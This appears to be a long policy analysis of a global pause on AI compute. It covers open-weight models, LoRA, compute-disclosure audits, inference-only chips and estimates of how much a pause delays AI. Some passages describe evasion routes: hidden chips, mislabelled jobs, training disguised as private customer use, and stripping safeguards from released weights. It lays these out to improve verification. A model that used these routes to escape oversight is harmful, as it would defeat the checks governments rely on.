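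The two approaches may become more similar over time. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the world as a whole. That would give them 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. A pause in 2031 would then mostly affect frontier developers, however governments designed it.

### How many people could the remainder serve?

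OpenAI serves around a billion people. If half of its compute goes to serving them, that was about 870,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and at that rate 4.2 million H100e could serve 4.8 billion people. Half of its likely compute in September 2026 was 2.4 million H100e, which gives a more cautious estimate of about 1.8 billion people. After a 99 percent cut, the same two rates give 480 million and 175 million people.

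These numbers assume that nobody else gets any chips. They also treat all users alike, though a programmer whose AI agents work all day needs far more compute than someone who asks for a recipe. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. A government that wanted the remaining compute to reach as many people as possible would probably have to ration agents.

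### Models that anyone can already run

Some developers publish the weights of their models, and nobody can recall the copies. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies make many of the best open models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, which is a rough guide to the gap between open and closed models. A pause that started today would therefore leave the public with models about as good as the best closed ones were half a year ago.

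The gap between American and Chinese developers could shrink during a pause. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work, for example by training on the answers of American models. If those models stayed available to customers, a rival with undeclared chips could keep learning from them.

Running a large open model takes little hardware compared with the amounts a register would cover. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory, enough for DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB and the working memory for many conversations at once. It counts as about 8 H100e, below even the MIRI draft's threshold of 16. A room just under 1,000 H100e could hold about 120 such servers. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves a model's size, usually with some loss of quality, and would let a trillion-parameter model fit on the same server.

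Smaller models can run on home computers. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, which take up about 8 GB at one byte each and fit on a common gaming graphics card. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) goes further, calling inference "entirely viable on commodity consumer and workstation hardware." That claim is much stronger for small models than for the best ones. The paper's first author has applied for patents on parts of the system it proposes.

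Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this costs almost nothing compared with training the model, and that there are no promising ideas for preventing it. The second claim is probably too strong, since developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, though that doesn't help with models they have already released. The post also points out that stolen weights, like published ones, can't be recalled.

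### What people could still do with them

Light fine-tuning would continue almost anywhere. The usual method, called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. If *W* is one of the model's grids of weights, with *d* rows and *k* columns, then:

*new weights = W + B × A*

*B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r* is a small number. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 with *r* = 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers to train, less than 1 percent of the grid's 16.8 million. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes a program that trains adapters on an Android phone. The program stops when the battery reaches 40 °C and resumes when it cools to 38 °C. An adapter can change a model's style, teach it a narrow task or weaken its refusals, but it's unlikely to turn an old model into a new frontier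 one.

Users could also get more out of an existing model by spending more compute on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including longer reasoning, software that lets the model work in many steps, and repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, and someone can recognize a correct answer, then:

*chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

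A model that succeeds at a task 5 percent of the time would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain is usually smaller. *Beyond Training* treats repeated attempts as a loophole in rules that limit only training. A pause that left inference alone would have the same loophole, while a blanket cut in compute would partly close it, because 50 attempts take 50 times the compute of one.

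Researchers could keep using AI to write code, read the literature and look for better algorithms, but they would have few chips for testing what they found. *AI breakout time* argues that each new model speeds up work on its successor, so the later a pause starts, the less extra work a cheater needs to reach dangerous capabilities. By the same reasoning, the models left running during the pause would also reduce the work a cheater has left to do.

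The pause would do least to reduce dangers from AI that already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that if someone has already trained a dangerous system, limits on training matter less and governments have to concentrate on inference. A blanket cut in compute would reduce the number of copies that could run at once, which might help against a mass cyberattack. It wouldn't stop a criminal with one server and an open model from looking for software flaws or writing convincing frauds.

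### Why not leave inference on?

Letting inference continue would avoid much of the economic damage of a pause. When talk of a pause pushed down chip stocks in September 2026, analysts said current models could keep serving customers while training slowed. Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown" in growth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

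AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simple stopgap rule that would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that this would stop safety research along with everything else. It compares the rule with one that moves the freed compute to safety research. That would keep useful work going, but inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable.

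*The Closing Window* names powering off the chips as the last resort if governments can't trust such checks, and notes that this would make restraint much more expensive. The main advantage of a blanket cut is therefore easier verification. Two recent proposals try to make the cheaper pause, in which chips keep running, verifiable too.

### Disclosing what the chips do

The first of these is verified compute allocation disclosure, which Lifland considers crucial to nearly every proposal less extreme than shutting off the GPUs (*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, 2026).

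Under the system Larsen and Dean describe, a company would log every job on its chips, recording the type of chip, how long the job ran, who started it and which data or model it used. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by whether they could make models more capable. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 supposedly harmless projects picked at random, and outside auditors would check them.

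Once the totals are trustworthy, a government can limit them. In Larsen and Dean's pair of examples, capabilities work falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, and 51 percent goes to customers. (The 66 percent seems to include customers' conversations that the company later trains on.)

The auditors would have to verify that the jobs they can see are what the company claims, and that the company has no other chips. A register would help a lot with the second task. On the first, Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method wouldn't withstand the pressure to cheat during a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even then.

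Six percent of a large developer's compute is still a lot. If the figure covers all the compute a company uses, OpenAI could have misreported the equivalent of about 290,000 H100s in September 2026, enough to complete a run of 5×10^27 FLOP in 11 months. The 6 percent is also a forecast, because no company has yet operated such a system under a binding limit.

A company could evade the audits by moving forbidden work to chips the auditors don't know about, or by labeling it as something else. Its researchers could also pose as customers who pay for privacy, for whom the company keeps no transcripts that auditors could read. Lifland argues that hidden chips threaten essentially every way of slowing AI, including a ban on large training runs, so every such measure would need an inventory of chips and a check on how companies use them. Larsen and Dean would also deter false reports by putting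 the disclosures in companies' financial statements.

Lifland objects to rules that only delay training runs because researchers would keep finding better algorithms. This would build up what he calls a "software overhang", which could cause a burst of progress once training resumed. Limiting the compute for experiments also slows algorithmic progress. A blanket cut in compute does this without having to classify workloads, so it should leave a smaller overhang than a ban on training alone.

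A pause could use both methods. After a 90 percent cut, auditors would need to examine jobs on 4.2 million H100e instead of 42 million. Many exempt sites would also have a narrow purpose, such as running a hospital's models. If the auditors missed 6 percent of the remaining compute, that would be about 250,000 H100e, spread over many users unless one developer had most of the exemptions.

### Chips that can only run models

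More than two dozen researchers proposed the "hardwired pause" in October 2026. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. As these became available, governments would retire the old ones. In an article for Mint, three of the researchers estimate that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

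Training requires steps that inference doesn't. The chip has to work backward through the model to find how much each weight contributed to an error, then store corrected weights. A designer can restrict those operations or, more drastically, build the weights of one approved model into the circuits, where nothing can overwrite them. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, stresses that no one could use such chips to advance frontier AI, even by stealing or smuggling them.

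The startup Taalas has built a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, into a chip called the HC1, which draws about 200 watts. Taalas claims that the chip produces 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as an Nvidia H200, but AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that nobody had published independent tests. The company had spent only $30 million on research and development by the launch in February, according to The Next Platform (2026). *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), co-written by researchers at Cambricon, proposes a similar design.

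Scaling it up would be harder. At the HC1's density, a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would need about 84 chips. A company also needs a new chip whenever it wants a new model, which makes the approach unattractive while models change every few months. Mint points out that a pause would remove that problem. But an approved model that turned out to have a dangerous flaw would be hard to fix.

Ordinary inference hardware is becoming more specialized too, but some of it can still train models. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how Nvidia, AMD and others now use separate chips for reading a prompt and for generating the answer. The chips that generate answers are often specialized, but the ones that read prompts are mostly still GPUs, which can also train models.

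Inspectors would have to watch the chip factories, count the existing chips and make sure that those still in use weren't being used to train AI. Krueger reports that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. Fithian is confident because chips leave long paper trails. For example, an American business that buys $10 million of computers will almost certainly tell the tax authorities, because it can deduct the cost.

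The figure of 99.9 percent seems much too high for the whole world. The missing 0.1 percent would be only 42,000 H100e, far less than the 660,000 that smugglers are thought to have moved into China. American tax records also reveal little about chips that a foreign government has hidden. Mint itself warns that the pause might fail if the census is not complete enough.

The researchers doubt that a country would keep training in secret, which is the usual objection to a pause. They argue that passing the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the country would have to disguise all of them as something else. Each side would also know that cheating could end an agreement that benefits both. Their argument is more convincing for the first few years than for the tenth, since better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a cheater needed.

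*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related problem, in which compute growth during a pause lets a secret project reach the frozen frontier sooner and leaves the other side less time to respond. In the paper's example, the agreement can hold through month 18.9, or month 25.5 if both sides do verified safety research. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the problem is worse under reallocation, which lets companies keep buying chips that can train AI models, than under a hardwired pause, which stops production of those chips.

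The old chips are the weakest part of the plan at the start, because inference-only chips would take time to build. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists measures, any one of which would make its author confident that chips declared to be running models weren't training them. A chip could prove that declared work took up more than 95 percent of its computation. Inspectors could instead wipe its memory every few minutes, which would erase a half-trained model. Or they could repeat the declared work elsewhere and compare the results closely enough to leave almost no room for hidden messages. The author knew of no prototype that met the thresholds, and Fithian told Nautilus that the tools are still in development. Until they work, governments would have to accept more risk or turn the old chips off, as in Buterin's version.

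| Design | What keeps running | What inspectors check | Claimed error or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket cut | At most a tenth of all compute | That the other chips are off | One to two years |
| Disclosure and reallocation | All chips, with less capabilities research | What each job is for | Error of about 6% |
| Hardwired pause | Approved models | Factories and old chips | Ten years or more |

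### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

Any rule that exempts inference has to account for reinforcement learning, because a model trains on its own attempts at a task, and generating those attempts is inference. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, this took four-fifths of the compute. If a developer ran that share on exempt chips, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e could handle the remaining fifth and so support a project five times its size.

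Larsen and Dean deal with this by looking at the purpose of the work. They count the attempts as inference inside the company, and as capabilities work if they help make a better model. They also track customers' conversations that the company later trains on. A rule that simply sent all compute to customers would miss these conversations, and a developer could save two years of them for when training resumed.

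Chips with built-in weights are a physical barrier to reinforcement learning, which needs attempts from a fairly recent version of the model, because they can run only the version built into them. But sources disagree about whether the HC1 is completely fixed. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* reports that nobody can fine-tune the built-in model without making a new chip, whereas AI Central describes memory on the HC1 for adapters. If AI Central is right, a developer could train an adapter elsewhere, load it onto thousands of inference-only chips, and repeat this after each round of attempts. Designers could leave out the adapter memory, but owners would then lose an easy way to correct the model's mistakes.

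## How much would a one-to-two-year cut slow frontier AI?

A two-year pause would probably delay frontier AI by about 1 to 1.6 years if governments also stopped factories from making AI chips. If the factories kept running, the lasting delay could be a few months or nothing. The range is wide mostly because researchers disagree about how much the search for better algorithms depends on chips.

### Turning a cut into years

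The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expects similar growth in 2026. If growth is steady, a cut takes the stock back by:

*years = log(stock before the cut ÷ stock after it) ÷ log(yearly growth)*

If compute grows threefold a year, a 90 percent cut returns the world to the compute it had 2.1 years earlier, and a 99 percent cut to what it had 4.2 years earlier. A 90 percent cut would have left 4.2 million H100e running in September 2026, about what manufacturers had sold by the middle of 2024. OpenAI's compute has grown faster, about fourfold a year, so the same cuts would take OpenAI back only 1.7 or 3.3 years.

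AI itself wouldn't go back to 2024, though, because developers would keep the models they had already trained. A developer that restarted in 2028 would build on the best models of 2026. Researchers would also keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. The delay is how much later AI reaches a given level of ability than it would have without the pause.

A year of delay would postpone an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, judging by *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale, on which the best models gained 0.55 points a year. Its data end in 2025, and a year may bring more progress now.

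### How quickly algorithms could make up the loss

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given result. If that fall is threefold, a model that takes 90 days to train this year will take 30 days on the same chips next year.

Estimates of the rate vary a lot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists 3-fold a year for the first phase of training, and both 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process. Ho and colleagues estimated about 6-fold. The highest estimates run from 16-fold to 60-fold, but they probably apply to the easier task of matching a model that someone else has already built. Small models may have improved only 1.5-fold a year.

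| Algorithmic progress per year | Years to make up a 90% cut | Years to make up a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 |

With threefold progress a year, the chips left after a 90 percent cut could do almost as much at the end of a two-year pause as the whole stock could at the start. With sixfold progress a year, they would reach the original stock's capability after about 15 months, and developers could spend the rest of the pause moving past the old frontier.

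None of these rates is well established. The estimate of 3.5 has a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 37, which includes most of the others. All the rates come from years when compute was growing quickly. If a pause left researchers with too few chips for their experiments and progress slowed from 3-fold to 1.5-fold a year, making up a tenfold loss would take 5.7 years instead of 2.1.

### Evidence that better algorithms need chips

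Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experiments are what limits algorithmic progress. They use an equation that economists apply to research in general:

*speed of algorithmic progress ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ*

*A* is the efficiency of current algorithms and *E* is the compute available for experiments. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much running more experiments helps.

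Whitfill and colleagues apply the equation to time horizons, a measure from the research organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this and the equation, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

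OpenAI's spending forecasts imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts that AI will reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If AI must complete the tasks 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years.

As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose algorithms barely differ between sizes. If the theory is right, each doubling of compute should lengthen the horizon by the same percentage. A single percentage explained about 91 percent of the variation within the families, or 95 percent after a correction for how developers had divided the compute. But this tests only the link between compute and ability, so the claim that algorithms need compute is still an assumption.

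The proportional rule can't be applied directly to a pause. By that rule, a 90 percent fall in compute would make horizons shrink, which is impossible while the old models still exist. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers expected a milder effect, in which limits on compute would slow the growth of horizons "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss.

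*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. An earlier study had found that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Together, all the tested changes gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older design called an LSTM. Adding estimates for untested improvements still left the total gain below 100-fold.

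They looked for the rest of the gain in larger models. Nearly all language models now use a design called the transformer, and its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. They extrapolated that the switch to transformers gave a 352-fold gain at the largest compute budgets in their study. A better balance between model size and training text added a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, and both are much smaller at low compute.

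This suggests that some of what analysts call algorithmic progress comes from using more chips, and would stop if compute stopped growing. Researchers with few chips might also overlook a method that works well only in large models.

The estimate for 2023 is a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate assumes about a million times more compute than the low end of the range used to fit the trend. A 90 percent cut is also only a tenfold reduction. At the rate the transformer's advantage has grown with compute, a training run with a tenth of the compute would lose a little more than half of that advantage. That is a serious loss, but a developer could make it up with a year of ordinary algorithmic progress.

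Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. If a pause kept compute low, developers would look for methods that work at low compute, and nobody knows how many such methods exist.

### Evidence that researchers can manage with fewer

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. Nine used negligible compute, usually because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, though some still needed many chips for a short test.

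Developing the transformer took about 4×10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips from 2016. One H100 could do that in little more than a day. So the innovation that gained the most from scale took little compute to invent, even if its full value became clear only later.

Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithms dramatically. His limits apply to each research group, and a pause would leave most groups with far more than eight H100s. If a 99 percent cut left 420,000 H100e, 420 groups could have 1,000 each.

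But his estimates include only published experiments, so they leave out failed attempts and later tests in larger models. They also leave out closed developers, which have the most compute. The computation used to develop a typical innovation has also grown 2.5-fold a year, and on current trends the median innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A pause in 2028 would therefore interfere with more research than one in 2020 would have.

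*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches an intermediate conclusion. It finds gains of up to 3.5-fold from improvements that work without much compute, but argues that the most important advances depend on large amounts of it.

### Can researchers replace chips?

A researcher with fewer chips can choose experiments more carefully, test ideas in smaller models, or spend more time on theory. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this can go. Economists call the measure the elasticity of substitution:

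*σ = % change in compute per researcher ÷ % change in researchers' pay relative to the price of compute*

σ measures how easily chips and researchers can replace each other. When chips become cheaper relative to researchers, companies buy many more chips per researcher if σ is high, but if it is close to zero, they still need the two in nearly fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They first estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips, at 2.58, which would mean researchers could largely replace chips. They then measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. These experiments have become more expensive as the models have grown. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate was statistically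 indistinguishable from zero, which would mean extra researchers are almost useless without extra chips.

The data are too weak to choose between the two results. They contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The staff numbers include salespeople, and some salaries come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also assume that research always used a third as much compute as training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research, but a discrepancy that large could completely change the second result.

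The next table shows what each answer would mean for a pause, assuming compute has a third of the weight in research and researchers two-thirds, algorithms normally improve threefold a year, and the speed of progress is proportional to total research effort.

| Can researchers replace chips? | Research effort left after a 90% cut | Algorithmic progress per year | Research effort left after a 99% cut | Algorithmic progress per year |
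|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily (σ = 2.58) | 62% | 2.0-fold | 54% | 1.8-fold |
| Partly (σ = 1) | 46% | 1.7-fold | 22% | 1.3-fold |
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 10% | 1.1-fold | 1% | 1.0-fold |

The first row is probably too optimistic about researchers, because companies have been adding chips for years and the data include no sudden loss close to 90 percent. But the last row leaves out everything Barnett found researchers doing with a handful of chips. A rate of about 1.5-fold seems a reasonable middle guess for a 90 percent cut, though anything from 1.1 to 3 is possible.

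### When AI does the research

A pause turns off chips but leaves human researchers at their desks. AI researchers run on the chips, so they would stop too.

Suppose AI supplies half the labor in AI research, and the remaining chips stay divided among their uses as before. A 90 percent cut would then leave 31 percent of research effort in the middle row of the table, instead of 46 percent. If AI supplied all the labor, the cut would leave 10 percent whatever the value of σ, because it would reduce experiments and research labor by the same proportion.

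The research would also be much faster before the cut. If automation had made it ten times as fast as it is now, a 90 percent cut would bring it back to roughly its present speed. A late pause could therefore remove most of the acceleration, but AI would still advance at about today's pace, which people already find worrying.

The greater danger is that AI improves its own algorithms so effectively that progress keeps speeding up without any new chips. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would happen. Better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is:

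*loop strength = return to research × extra research effort per point of ability × points of ability gained from better algorithms*

Above 1, progress speeds up on its own. Below 1, it gradually slows unless people add more researchers or chips.

The paper sets the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A model gains about 6.5 points when its algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The loop therefore reaches 1 if each additional point raises research effort by 15 percent.

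Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent, which gives a loop strength of about 0.6. The estimate comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them four times as productive. Anthropic's best model had gained 16 points since early 2025, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but also that the effect of each point is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its own coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months.

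While the loop is below 1, a pause would also weaken it, because progress tends to slow when the supply of chips stops growing. If the loop rose above 1, a pause might not hold AI back for long unless experiments were still a bottleneck. Some models of automated research leave out that bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, covers only AI replacing human labor and sets aside limits on experiments and training, so its results can't show how well a pause would work.

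This omission matters because, according to Whitfill and Wu, even an unlimited number of AI researchers couldn't cause an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips if chips and researchers can't replace each other. The only exception would be if new ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

### The rebound

If factories kept working and the world's stock of chips kept tripling every year, the 42 million H100e of September 2026 would grow to almost 380 million in two years. When a two-year, 90 percent cut ended, developers would go from running a tenth of the old stock to running nine times the old stock, a 90-fold increase.

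That is the extreme case, because demand for new chips would probably fall. If factories instead kept making about 9 million H100e a quarter, roughly their output in the third quarter of 2026, the stock would reach about 114 million after two years, 2.7 times the original. If governments closed the production lines, the stock would stay at its original level.

New algorithms would add to the jump. Lifland warns that unused improvements could also be stolen or spread to other developers before training resumes. If algorithms improved threefold a year during a two-year pause and the stock of chips grew ninefold, the two together would be worth 81 times the original compute, the same progress the world would have made without a pause. All of it would become available within weeks, when safety researchers would have the least time to examine each new model.

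Governments could avoid this by bringing chips back slowly. If the compute in use started at the remaining tenth and could at most triple each year, it would take 2.1 years to return to its old level. The total delay would be longer than the pause. But owners would have to accept idle chips for two more years, when the emergency that justified the pause might seem to be over.

### The net delay

Multiplying the stock of chips by the efficiency of algorithms gives a rough measure of how far AI can advance. If each normally grows threefold a year, their product grows ninefold, and:

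*net delay = length of pause − log(growth in chips × growth in algorithms during the pause) ÷ log(9)*

Growth in chips means the change from the stock before the pause to the stock that returns after it. Suppose factories close for two years while algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, or 2.25-fold in total. AI would normally make that much progress in about four and a half months, so the pause delays it by a little over 1.6 years.

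| Algorithmic progress during a two-year pause | Chip production stops | Production stays constant | Stock keeps tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year (no slowdown) | 1.0 years | 0.5 years | 0 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 1.6 years | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |
| 1.1-fold a year | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |

If production stopped, a one-year pause would delay AI by 0.5 to 1 year, half as much as a two-year pause. The results also depend on how fast algorithms normally improve. If they improve 6-fold and a pause doesn't slow them, even a two-year pause with factories closed would delay AI by only about nine months. If they improve 60-fold, the delay would be five months.

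The table's assumptions fit Buterin's estimate that existing data centers would take at most four years to achieve what a larger build-out would in two. If chips and algorithms each improve threefold a year, two years of normal progress produces an 81-fold gain, and algorithms alone would take exactly four years to produce the same gain.

The depth of the cut isn't in the formula, so once all the chips are back on, a 99 percent cut has delayed AI more than a 90 percent cut only if it slowed algorithms more. In the middle row of the substitution table, a two-year pause with closed factories would delay AI by 1.5 years with a 90 percent cut and 1.8 years with a 99 percent cut. A deeper cut would still hold AI back much more during the pause itself, which might matter more if a dangerous AI were already running.

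The formula leaves out the time developers would need to restart clusters and train new models, which could add several months to the delay. It also leaves out covert projects and the possibility that someone gathers the remaining chips for one large training run, either of which could shorten the delay.

### Is a year worth a hundred?

These estimates help to test Buterin's claim that a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred complacent ones. (He introduces this by writing that the value of one to two years "should not be overstated", but must mean understated.)

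A pause delays AI by less time than it lasts. If factories close and a two-year pause delays AI by 1 to 1.6 years, each year of delay requires 15 to 24 months of pause. Two years of lost rent and idle deliveries would cost $0.8 trillion, or $500 billion to $800 billion per year of delay. If the stock of chips kept tripling and algorithmic progress didn't slow, the pause wouldn't delay AI, however hard people worked. Governments could also start a wartime effort without turning off any chips, so only the additional time counts in favor of the pause.

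Working a hundred times as fast would take at least a hundred times the effort, and probably more, because people working at the same time get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their equation for AI research. If each doubling of effort made research only 1.4 times as fast, a hundredfold speed-up would take 10,000 times the effort.

A hundredfold increase in staff is imaginable only in a very small field. Governments could pay 10,000 people to work on verifying AI instead of the hundred or so at the 2026 workshop, though most would be beginners. Cybersecurity and medicine already employ too many people to grow that much. Some defensive work, such as clinical trials and replacing old software in hospitals and power plants, is also hard to speed up. Much AI safety research needs chips, so a blanket cut would slow it too unless governments exempted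 it.

The ratio of a hundred is therefore much too high for most of the work Buterin has in mind, but a pause could be worthwhile at a far lower ratio. If an emergency effort went five times as fast as ordinary work, a delay of 1 to 1.6 years would allow as much additional preparation as five to eight years of ordinary work.
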